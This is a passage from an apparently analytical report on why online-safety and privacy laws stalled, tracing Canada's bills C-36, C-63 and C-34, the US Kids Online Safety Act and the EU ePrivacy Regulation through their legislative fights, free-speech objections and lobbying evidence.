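At first the government dealt separately with people who post hatred online and the platforms that carry it. On 23 June 2021, the day the Commons rose for the summer, the justice minister introduced C-36, which covered only the people who post it. The bill would have let Canadians complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission about online hate speech, a remedy that Parliament had abolished in 2013. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called an election on 15 August, and the bill lapsed 53 days after it was introduced.

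The government published its plan for platforms as a technical paper for consultation on 29 July 2021, about two weeks before the election call. The plan covered child sexual exploitation, terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech and intimate images shared without consent. Platforms would have had to look for such content, act within 24 hours on any post that a user flagged, and report some of the content to the police.

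As in Britain, critics expected companies that faced large fines to delete any doubtful post. Whether a post is hate speech often depends on context that a moderator can't establish in a day. Critics also expected automated filters to misread posts by the minorities the law was supposed to protect, and the reporting duty would then have passed those mistakes to the police. The government's summary of the replies, published in February 2022, recorded all these complaints. The Liberals had promised during the campaign to introduce a bill within the first 100 days of the new term, but they missed that deadline.

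In March 2022 the government appointed an advisory group of twelve experts, who favoured requiring companies to manage the risks of their services over requiring them to judge every post by a deadline. C-63 followed this advice two years later, keeping the 24-hour rule only for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. This greatly weakened the 2019 promise, but it was sensible because moderators can usually recognise such material without knowing much about the context.

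### What C-63 joined together

Justice Minister Arif Virani introduced Bill C-63 on 26 February 2024. Part 1 would have given social media services a duty to act responsibly, Canada's equivalent of Britain's duty of care, by taking adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content. Part 4 would have strengthened the law that requires internet providers to report child abuse material.

Parts 2 and 3 dealt with individuals, and Part 2 applied offline as well as online. The Charter Statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024), describes three changes that became notorious:

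- A new hate crime offence would have applied to anyone who committed any federal offence out of hatred, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The maximum for advocating genocide would also have risen from five years to life.
- A judge could have imposed a "peace bond" on a person who seemed likely to commit a hate offence. Its conditions could have included staying at home at set hours, and a person who refused the bond could have gone to prison for up to a year.
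- The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal could have ordered a person who posted hate speech to pay up to $20,000 to a victim whom the post identified, and a penalty of up to $50,000.

The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association objected in *What's in Bill C-63 and why we are alarmed* (2024) that the bill's life sentence could apply to any federal crime, and that its peace bond would restrict people who had done nothing illegal. The Canadian Association of University Teachers reported in *Federal government introduces online harms bill* that former chief justice Beverley McLachlin expected constitutional challenges to the hate provisions.

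The Justice Department replied that a maximum is not a typical sentence. The Supreme Court has held that a high maximum without a mandatory minimum does not in itself breach the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, because the judge must still fit the sentence to the crime. This is a good answer to the fear that a vandal would get life in prison, but it does not address what happens before trial, when a defendant who faces even a theoretical life sentence has more reason to plead guilty to something else.

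The department noted that the Criminal Code already contained orders similar to the proposed peace bond, for example against people who seem likely to injure someone, and that courts had upheld them. A judge would have needed reasonable grounds to fear an offence, and the Attorney General would have had to consent to each application. But some of the offences consist of speech, so judges would sometimes have had to predict what a person was going to say. That is harder than predicting violence and more likely to deter lawful speech.

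The department's legal case was strongest on the human rights complaints. The bill took its definition of hatred from a 2013 Supreme Court judgment, which requires detestation or vilification and excludes content that merely offends or humiliates. Courts had upheld earlier versions of the same law, but Parliament had abolished the remedy, so a favourable Charter analysis was not going to settle the political argument.

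Part 1 was easier to defend because platforms would not have had to search for harmful posts or police private messages, and the Act would not have penalised users. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) endorsed the bill's aims but objected to the new regulator's vast authority and to the threats to expression, privacy and liberty.

### Why C-63 stuck

Because the bill was bundled, MPs could not approve the rules for platforms in principle without approving the rest. A member who wanted those rules but feared the life sentence had one vote on both at second reading, and the Liberals, without a majority, needed votes from another party. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who had co-chaired the expert group, urged a Commons committee to pass Part 1 after careful study and amendment, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

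Virani gave way on 4 December 2024, announcing that the government would move ahead with Parts 1 and 4 and handle the hate provisions separately. By then the bill had been in the Commons for more than nine months without completing second reading. The Conservatives had blocked almost all other business since late September by keeping the House debating the government's refusal to hand over documents about a green technology fund.

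On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation, and at his request the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session without an election, and unfinished government bills lapse. In Canada, the Commons can vote in the next session to revive a bill at the stage it had reached, but it had no chance to revive C-63 because Mark Carney, the new prime minister, called an election on 23 March. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in the same way (see "What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments").

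Bundling made C-63 slower and easier to attack, as Virani effectively admitted when he decided to split the bill. But the deadlock would probably have stopped a narrower bill that autumn too. Bundling also does not explain why, in the seven years and two months between the Liberals' promise and December 2026, Parliament had a bill regulating platforms before it for only about 16 months. Ministers spent the rest of that time on the pandemic, a proposal they had to abandon, two elections and repeated redesign. Lobbying by the platforms may have played a part, but the public record does not establish that it did. Government of Canada (2026), a backgrounder on C-34, records "targeted engagement with industry" before that bill but does not describe its effect.

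### What the government changed in C-34

Carney's government put the criminal provisions on hate into a separate bill, C-9, which has since become law. The government has not revived the human rights complaints. It reconvened its expert group in spring 2026, and on 10 June Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. C-34 covers the same seven categories of harmful content as C-63, as Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes, but differs in most other respects.

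| | C-63 (2024) | C-34 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to hate crime law and human rights complaints | Yes | No |
| Services | Social media | Social media, AI chatbots and other online services that the government may add |
| Minimum age for an account | None | 16, which the government intends to set by regulation, with exemptions |
| Regulator | A commission, an ombudsperson and a support office | A commission |
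| Largest administrative penalty | $10 million or 6 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher | $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher |

The chatbot duties are new. Operators would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots give users harmful content or behave harmfully, and have measures for intervening when a user is in crisis. C-63 would have regulated only services on which people share content with one another, so it would not have covered a teenager's conversation with a chatbot about suicide.

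The cut in penalties weakens the bill but has attracted much less attention than the age limit. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) gives 3 percent as the maximum for administrative penalties. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) explains that a company convicted of an offence, such as disobeying the regulator's order, could pay more, up to $20 million or 5 percent. The government's backgrounder mentions penalties but not the reduction, so the reason for it is unclear.

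Ministers seem to have learned from C-63 to keep prison sentences out of a bill about platforms and to present it as a child safety measure. This has not satisfied everyone who opposed C-63. *Death by a thousand clicks* (2025), by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, treats C-36, C-63 and C-9 as parts of one "creeping change", along with bills on streaming, news and cybersecurity. Opponents who share this view will see a split bill as two intrusions.

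C-34 reached the Commons heritage committee within five months, a stage its predecessor, C-63, never got to. Unbundling does not account for all of this progress, however, because the Liberals now have a majority and the House is no longer deadlocked.

### The details left to regulations

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as worded at first reading, lets the government set by regulation how many users a social media service or chatbot must have before the duties apply. The government may also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk. Other websites and apps are covered only if the minister directs the regulator to study them, the regulator concludes that they pose a significant risk of harm to children, and the government then makes regulations. The digital rights group OpenMedia warns in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that the bill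 could reach cloud storage, gaming and message boards. The text allows this, but only after several public steps.

C-63 also left user thresholds to regulations, but C-34 leaves more to them, including the age limit. According to its summary, C-34 requires minimum ages for accounts only "if provided for by regulations". The government's explainer, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, accurately describes a minimum age of 16 as something the government "intends" to implement. Parliament could therefore pass the bill without any child losing an account, although newspapers and several Liberal MPs have called it a ban.

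There is a reasonable case for leaving details to regulations, since MPs cannot easily amend a statute each time a new kind of app becomes popular. Geist (2026), a law professor and persistent critic of the bill, is less sympathetic. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, he counts dozens of important questions that the bill leaves open. When challenged, one government MP replied that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist finds implausible. The law firm Osler says in *Bill C-34 at a glance* that nobody will know exactly which services the law covers until draft regulations appear. Britain's experience with Ofcom's register of the largest services suggests that settling such details can take years.

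### Amendments and the order of the age rules

The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November 2026. Miller appeared before it on 1 December and afterwards told journalists that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, although he thought the bill already protected free expression (Karadeglija, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*, 2026). By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). After that, the bill must pass a final vote in the Commons and then pass the Senate.

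Miller has suggested adding video games, which he considers less studied than social media, to Bill C-34 (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*). The bill already lets the government add them by regulation, so an amendment would mainly save time and give MPs a vote.

Hate speech remains contentious even without the criminal provisions. C-34 defines it by the civil standard of fomenting detestation or vilification, and the Conservatives want the stricter criminal test of "intense and extreme" hatred. The government can answer that the bill imposes no prison sentences and does not order platforms to remove hate speech, only child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The CCLA is still concerned that companies will suppress lawful posts to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill,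 minister says*. Critics of the 2021 paper made the same argument, but it is weaker against C-34, because companies can comply by promoting hateful posts less and have no 24-hour deadline for judging them.

C-34's age limit could take effect before the new Digital Safety Commission is ready to grant exemptions from it, a risk that neither earlier bill created. A platform can win an exemption if the Commission finds that it protects children well enough. This gives companies a stronger reason to make their services safer than a flat ban like Australia's does (see "Two promises that became law quickly"). During the October debate, a Conservative MP, citing the government's own estimates, said that appointing the regulator and making its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more.

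In the meantime, platforms would have to determine the age of every user, including adults. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog on Canadian media policy, expects them to recognise most adults from their past activity and to ask people who seem close to 16 for photo identification or a face scan. A platform might then get an exemption after collecting data it would no longer need. OpenMedia also asked the committee to rethink the age checks and make the Commission more independent, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

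The order of these steps also affects the bill's chances in court. A temporary ban on all under-16s is harder to justify under the Charter when the bill allows for the possibility that some platforms could be safe for them. A French court blocked a ban on social media for under-15s in August 2026. C-34's Charter Statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the Commons on 19 October, four months after the bill. It lists freedom of expression first among the rights affected.

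Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can assess platforms' safety plans and grant exemptions. The delay would remove most of the unnecessary age checks but postpone the measure the government has advertised most. If C-34 became law in mid-2027 and the regulator needed 12 to 18 months, the limit would start in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, almost nine years after the Liberals' original promise. Miller did not take up her proposal when he appeared before the committee, and the Conservatives did not ask his officials how else they would avoid unnecessary checks.

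## The Kids Online Safety Act in the United States Congress

The British and Canadian promises came from governments that could introduce their own bills and usually decide when to debate them. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) came from two senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who introduced it in February 2022. Their central promise was to give social media and similar services a duty of care towards minors. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own version without the duty of care. Neither version had become law at the start of December 2026, nearly five years after the sponsors made their pledge.

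### Who decides when Congress votes

Members of Congress who sponsor a bill and promise to fight for it cannot guarantee a vote on it. The chair of the relevant committee in each chamber decides whether the committee considers the bill, and the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House then largely controls whether it reaches the full chamber. House members can force a vote if 218 of them, a majority, sign a discharge petition, but few members of the Speaker's party want to defy their leaders publicly.

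Popularity does not remove these obstacles. KOSA had 75 cosponsors in the 100-member Senate in August 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). Yet it had waited months for a place on that committee's agenda. CT Mirror reported that supporters at a rally in May chanted "Mark it up" at the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, who backed the bill but would not commit to a date. The committee voted on the bill three months later.

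The fastest way through the Senate is unanimous consent, under which a bill passes at once if no senator objects. One objection forces the majority leader to either drop the bill or spend several days on procedural votes. In July 2024 Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, were blocking unanimous consent for the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids' Bill* (2024). Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, chose to hold the votes, and the Senate passed the bill before the end of the month.

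### How the duty changed and then disappeared

The sponsors rewrote the duty several times, mostly to answer the complaint that it would censor lawful speech. The 2022 text required platforms to reduce harms from both the material they carried and the way minors used them. By 2024 the duty covered only design features. That February the sponsors also took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and left it to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. LGBT groups had feared that hostile state officials would use the duty against posts about gay and transgender teenagers. In December the sponsors published another text, negotiated with the social network X, that covered anxiety and depression only when the symptoms were clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use.

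These concessions did not win over the leaders of the House. A House committee approved a version in September 2024. The text put to that committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024), still contained a duty of care. Speaker Mike Johnson never called a vote. In December he told a reporter that lawmakers had to be sure the duty would not lead to violations of free speech, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

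Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025, with the leaders of both parties in the Senate, Schumer and John Thune, as cosponsors (U.S. Senate, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2025). The House version, one of 19 child safety bills that a subcommittee considered that December, left out the duty of care. In February 2026 a bipartisan group of 40 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to advance the Senate bill and reject the House one (NAAG, *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress*, 2026).

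The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 March 2026, in a party-line vote, as part of a package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. In June the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that allowed states to pass stricter laws. House Republicans had wanted to hold platforms responsible only for users they actually knew were minors, but they also accepted responsibility for users the platforms should have known were minors.

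Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) lists other late changes. The negotiators removed a requirement that platforms' policies take technical feasibility into account, and a clause saying the bill did not require anyone to weaken encryption. Both provisions resemble the protections that WhatsApp and Signal wanted in Britain. The House removed the bill's central duty but made several other parts tougher on companies.

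House leaders put the package to a vote on 29 June under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. It passed by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than it needed. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved their version, which includes the duty, by voice vote.

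### One recommendation feed under each text

Suppose a 14-year-old girl follows a few fitness accounts and pauses on a video about living on 600 calories a day. The platform's recommendation system detects the pause and shows her similar videos, which make up most of her feed within a few weeks. Every video is lawful, and she never searched for any of them.

*Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, compares what each text would require. The Senate bill would require platforms to exercise reasonable care in creating and using any design feature, to prevent and mitigate a list of harms to minors that includes eating disorders. The sponsors have in mind features such as recommendation systems. The FTC could ask whether the company should have foreseen the danger and what it did about it.

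Reasonable care might mean testing the system with accounts that imitate teenagers, limiting how many diet videos appear in a row, or turning off autoplay for minors. The bill does not specify which of these measures to use, so the company would have to decide, and the FTC might later disagree. The company would not have to delete the videos, and the text introduced in 2025 would still let minors search for them.

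Under the House text, the platform needs reasonable policies on four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; the sale or use of drugs, alcohol, tobacco or gambling; and financial harm from deceptive practices. Eating disorders are not among them, so the company would not need a policy about this girl's feed. She could still turn off personalised recommendations or limit them to certain categories, and the platform would have to offer controls on features that encourage compulsive use. Her parents could restrict her time on the service.

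These controls would help a family that has already noticed the problem. A girl who is absorbed in the videos has little reason to turn them off, and her parents may not know what her feed contains. The duty in the Senate bill would require the company to look for the problem before anyone complained.

In other cases, such as drug sales, which are on both lists, the two texts would have much the same effect. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the committee about young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

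| | Senate bill, August 2026 | House KIDS Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in the design of features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms covered | The four kinds in the House text, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and diagnosable anxiety or depression related to it | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, deceptive practices |
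| Services covered | Social media, online video games, messaging and video streaming | Services whose main purpose is sharing users' content |
| When a platform "knows" that a user is a minor | It actually knows, or the circumstances fairly imply it | It knows or should have known |
| Controls on private messages | None specified | Required, for teenagers and for parents |

The House version is stricter about private messages, which the sponsors tend to overlook when they criticize that version. If a stranger contacts a child directly, the House's controls might matter more than the Senate's duty of care.

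### The First Amendment objection

Opponents argue that the duty regulates speech, even though its wording refers to design. If the same system had shown the girl baking videos in exactly the same way, nobody would accuse the company of failing to prevent an eating disorder, so its liability depends partly on what the videos depict. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

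The vague term "reasonable care" makes the problem worse. John Perrino, an Internet Society expert who has taken no position on the bill, told The Record that the meaning of "reasonable" could change from one administration to the next. Opponents expect cautious companies to hide useful material as well, such as advice on healthy eating or information about being gay. British critics predicted the same effect from the duty on harmful but lawful content that ministers removed in 2022.

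The sponsors reply that the duty governs how companies build their products and does not tell them which posts to delete. This is persuasive for endless scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications, which encourage compulsive use whatever the videos are about, but less so for eating disorders. *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025), a December appeal from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, described a duty to stop algorithms from pushing dangers on minors, including the promotion of suicide and eating disorders. A company can do that only by identifying which videos promote them. A duty confined to compulsive use would be easier to defend in court, but it would apply to the girl's feed only if she was also using the app compulsively.

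The Supreme Court has not decided whether a duty of care like the bill's would regulate protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case brought by a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, the majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to a user's behaviour, and some children's feeds may work that way.

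Lower courts have had to draw the line themselves, and two decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states suggest where it may fall. In 2024 that court kept in place a block on a California requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material online. In 2025 it refused to block most of California's limits on "addictive feeds" for minors, partly because NetChoice had not shown that all such feeds were expressive. If other courts take the same approach, the duty in the Senate bill is most likely to be blocked where it covers eating disorders and suicide, and least likely where it covers compulsive use.

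The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) similarly explains that courts may apply a different test to each provision of the House package, and that some limits on design features may not restrict speech at all. For those limits, a court asks only whether the law has a conceivable rational basis, which nearly every law does.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites verify their users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The ruling largely settles whether the law can require age checks on sites with a certain amount of material that is obscene for minors, but not on social media, where most posts are as lawful for a 14-year-old as for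 an adult. In August, Cruz cited the ruling in support of a separate bill on pornography sites.

Both versions of KOSA state that they do not require platforms to verify ages, but a platform that must protect everyone it should have known was a minor has a strong reason to check. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to rely on driver's licences, passports, facial scans and guesses based on users' activity. His objection applies equally to both versions, so the House did not address it by removing the duty of care.

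Several other opponents, like Mullin's group, have no social media business to protect. The American Civil Liberties Union condemned the Senate's 2024 vote. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of incentives for censorship. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objected to the House version too, arguing that the government may punish people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign the means itself.

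The prospect of a lawsuit influenced KOSA's text years before any court could review it. Government lawyers' advice has a similar effect in Britain, but in private. House leaders had a plausible legal concern, but it does not fully explain what they did. They could have kept a narrower duty on compulsive use, or passed the Senate's duty with a clause preserving the rest of the Act if a court struck that duty down. Opponents would answer that Congress should not pass a duty it expects a court to strike down, and that companies might start hiding lawful posts before any judge ruled.

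### How much lobbying explains

Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, giving their total lobbying spending and the issues they lobbied on, often with bill numbers. They do not have to divide the total between bills or state whether they supported or opposed them. Meta reported spending about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023 and more than $24 million in 2024, the year of the Senate vote, but those totals also cover AI, privacy and every other subject it lobbied on. Microsoft, which supported KOSA, reported about $10 million in 2024. The filings therefore do not show how much companies spent trying to defeat the bill, and they omit most spending on advertising and think tanks.

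The industry was also divided. Snap, X and Microsoft had endorsed the bill by early 2024, and Apple did so in 2025. Apple and Microsoft depend much less on recommended feeds than Meta does, so the duty would have burdened them less. NetChoice opposed the Senate bill throughout. Zach Lilly, its director of government affairs, called the amended House bill "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's, though he thought it would also fail the First Amendment test. In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), an unnamed industry source said companies were more used to working under the House's "reasonable" standard than under a duty of care.

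Casper (2026) reports in *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* that Blumenthal and Cantwell accused House Republicans of weakening the bill under pressure from technology companies. The allegation fits the outcome, because the House dropped the provision that the industry disliked most. Cantwell also said the House text would let companies escape lawsuits like those they had recently lost in California and New Mexico. This seems overstated, because the text expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law and overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

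Other parts of the June compromise are harder to explain as a favour to the industry. House Republicans gave up their broad override of state child safety laws and accepted the tougher test of what a platform knows. They also left out an override of state AI laws, which Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* called a major Silicon Valley priority (see "What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments"). Senators heard from the same companies in 2024 and still voted 91 to 3 for the duty.

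The House differed from the Senate mainly in its leaders, who distrusted the bill's duty of care and controlled whether members could vote on it. Speaker Mike Johnson gave free speech as his reason, and groups with no commercial interest gave the same reason, so it was not only an industry argument. But lobbyists need to persuade only the few leaders who control the agenda, and spending totals and voting records would not show whether they had succeeded. The public evidence therefore cannot show whether companies changed the leaders' minds or simply agreed with them.

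### Paul's second objection

On 30 September 2026 supporters tried to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, and Paul objected. He opened with almost the same words as his speech against the bill two years earlier, which is in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), and again argued that the duty was unprecedented and would stifle protected speech. The Senate then left Washington until after the November elections, according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion article that takes Paul's side.

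In 2024 his opposition had delayed the bill by only a few days, because Schumer was willing to use the Senate's time. Thune, now the majority leader, had not used the Senate's time this way, although he had cosponsored the bill in 2025. Josh Withrow, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank who opposes the duty, had predicted in August that Thune might avoid the long procedure so close to an election. Thune also had less to gain than Schumer, because House leaders had already made clear they would not accept the duty. The same Congress had passed the much narrower Take It Down Act in its first five months (see "Two promises that became law quickly").

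Any version that both chambers have not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as KOSA did in 2023 and 2025. Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, and a win would remove the bill's leading Republican from the Senate. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, was somewhat encouraged in August by the House's concessions on state laws and on what platforms should know about their users' ages. Negotiators in the new Congress could start from those agreements, but they would still have to agree on the duty of care.

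## The European Union's ePrivacy Regulation, withdrawn after eight years

The European Union's ePrivacy Regulation, like the Kids Online Safety Act, stalled between two lawmaking bodies that wanted different laws. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2017 to protect the privacy of calls, messages and web browsing. The European Parliament adopted a position that October, but the Council of national governments took until February 2021 to adopt its own. The two never agreed on a text, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. It has since tried to save part of the cookie rules through another bill, which was still unfinished in December 2026.

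### What the regulation would have changed

The EU already had a law on the subject, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. A directive sets requirements that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly everywhere. The Directive protects the confidentiality of calls and messages and requires consent for most cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device to do things like remember a shopping basket or let advertisers follow a person from site to site. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) acknowledged that the consent rule had failed, because websites asked people to accept tracking they did not understand. The Directive also generally did not cover services such as WhatsApp, Skype and web-based email.

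The proposal kept the consent rule for cookies but moved the main choice into the browser. Anyone installing a browser would have had to choose a privacy setting, and the options had to include blocking cookies from third parties such as advertising networks. Websites could still have asked individual visitors to reconsider, and they would not have needed consent to count their own visitors. The Commission expected many cookie banners to disappear and estimated that businesses would save €948.8 million, or 70 percent of their compliance costs. It conceded that advertisers might find it harder to get consent.

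The regulation would have required companies to get consent before processing the content of messages, except to deliver them or keep networks secure. It would also have restricted the use of metadata, which records who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. A list of calls to a cancer clinic can reveal an illness even if nobody has listened to the calls. Companies could have used metadata without consent for purposes such as billing, service quality and stopping fraud, but not for anything else.

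The Commission wanted the ePrivacy Regulation to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on how organisations may use information about identifiable people. The ePrivacy Regulation would have added rules for communications, including companies' communications, which the GDPR does not protect. It borrowed the GDPR's definition of consent, its enforcement authorities and its largest fines, up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. A joint start would have let companies adapt to both laws at once, but the deadline left lawmakers only 16 months to adopt the regulation. The GDPR had taken more than four years from proposal to adoption.

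### How the EU makes a law, and where this one stopped

After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each settle a position. In Parliament, a committee drafts the position and the full chamber can challenge it. In the Council, national officials negotiate in a working party until their ambassadors approve a negotiating mandate. The country holding the six-month presidency chairs the working party. Approval usually requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council each vote on the agreed text.

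The treaties set no deadline for this first round, so governments that cannot agree may negotiate for years. A proposal also does not lapse at a European election, and it can remain pending until the Commission withdraws it.

Parliament's civil liberties committee adopted its position on 19 October 2017 by 31 votes to 25, according to Agence Europe's *E-privacy, MEPs want to ban cookie walls*. Parliament was divided, and the member who drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, published as the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2017), did not welcome the proposal at all. Parliament still had a mandate within ten months, then waited more than three years for the Council.

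According to EDRi's *Data retention, location data, cookie banners*, eight successive presidencies worked on the file. Germany alone had produced five versions by November 2020. Ambassadors finally approved a mandate on 10 February 2021, with Germany and Austria abstaining.

The trilogues opened on 20 May 2021 with the less contentious chapters, on matters such as caller identification, marketing calls and penalties. In a note that November (Council of the EU, 2021), the presidency reported that officials had met six times and seemed to have exhausted the possible compromises on those chapters. They had not yet opened the chapter on cookies, confidentiality and metadata. The Council redacted the suggested concessions when it published the note, so the public cannot see how far governments were willing to move. BfDI's *E-Privacy Regulation*, a summary by Germany's data protection commissioner,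 attributes the failure to significant differences between Parliament and the Council that the talks could not overcome.

### What the three institutions wanted

| | Commission, 2017 | Parliament, 2017 | Council, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Consent, which people could give or refuse through browser settings | Consent, privacy-protecting settings by default, and a ban on cookie walls | Consent, with no duty on browsers, and cookie walls allowed under conditions |
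| Metadata | Consent, with exceptions such as billing and fraud | Consent, with similarly narrow exceptions | More exceptions, including research, statistics, emergencies and some new purposes |
| Data retention | No specific clause, but countries could keep national laws that respected court rulings | No specific clause | EU or national law could make companies keep metadata for a limited period, which could be extended |

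The European Parliament announced in *Stronger privacy rules for online communications* that it wanted to ban cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. Under the ban, a newspaper that depended on targeted advertising would have had to admit readers who refused tracking. The governments' negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), would normally have let the newspaper turn those readers away if it offered an equivalent service without tracking.

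The dispute over metadata was about when companies could reuse it. Suppose a phone company wanted to map how crowds move through a city, using location records it had collected to connect calls. The Commission's text would have required customers' consent if the company could not make the map with anonymous data. The Council's text would have let the company proceed without consent if the new purpose was compatible with the original one and the company replaced names with codes and shared only anonymous results. The company would still have had to tell customers and let them object.

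### Governments' own interest in the records

Police and intelligence services use metadata to trace suspects, which is possible only if somebody has kept it. After the Court of Justice struck down the EU's data retention directive in 2014, several governments kept national laws that required phone companies to store everyone's records. In 2016 the Court ruled that EU law did not allow general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime.

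That ruling rested on the ePrivacy Directive. A government that orders a phone company to store records is making an exception to the Directive's confidentiality rule, so EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, applies to the order. Replacing the Directive therefore gave governments a chance to rewrite the provisions behind a series of judgments that many of them disliked. In October 2020 the Court extended its reasoning to orders made for national security, but it allowed general retention for a limited time when there was a serious threat.

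Four months later, the Council's mandate contained one clause permitting retention laws and another excluding national security activities from the regulation. The exclusion applied "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", even if it was a private company acting at a public authority's request. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives green light to draft regulation on confidentiality*, these two points were among the last that governments adjusted before the vote.

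eucrim's *Council Agrees on Negotiating Mandate for E-Privacy Regulation* reads the retention clause as an attempt to fit the 2020 rulings, and its wording, which requires any such law to be necessary and proportionate, supports that. The exclusion is harder to defend in this way. It would have put orders to phone companies outside the regulation, and so removed much of the legal ground on which the Court had reviewed them. The EDPB, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, raised concerns about the retention clause and about a related one letting companies process data to comply with crime laws.

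Governments had an obvious interest of their own in these clauses. Industry lobbying explains them poorly, because storing records for the police costs phone companies money and earns them little. The Council took four years partly because governments were also divided over cookies and commercial uses of metadata. The clauses widened the gap between the Council and Parliament and probably made a compromise harder, but the public record does not show that the trilogues broke down over retention, which negotiators had not reached by November 2021.

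### What the lobbying evidence supports

The Commission's 2016 consultation recorded what companies wanted before there was a draft regulation. Of its 421 replies, 186 came from industry. Among industry respondents, 63.4 percent saw no need for special confidentiality rules for communications, and only 36.2 percent favoured extending the rules to messaging apps. Two-thirds wanted the provisions on traffic and location data simply repealed. On cookies, 58.3 percent preferred some form of self-regulation, whereas 81.2 percent of citizens wanted manufacturers to sell devices with privacy settings already on.

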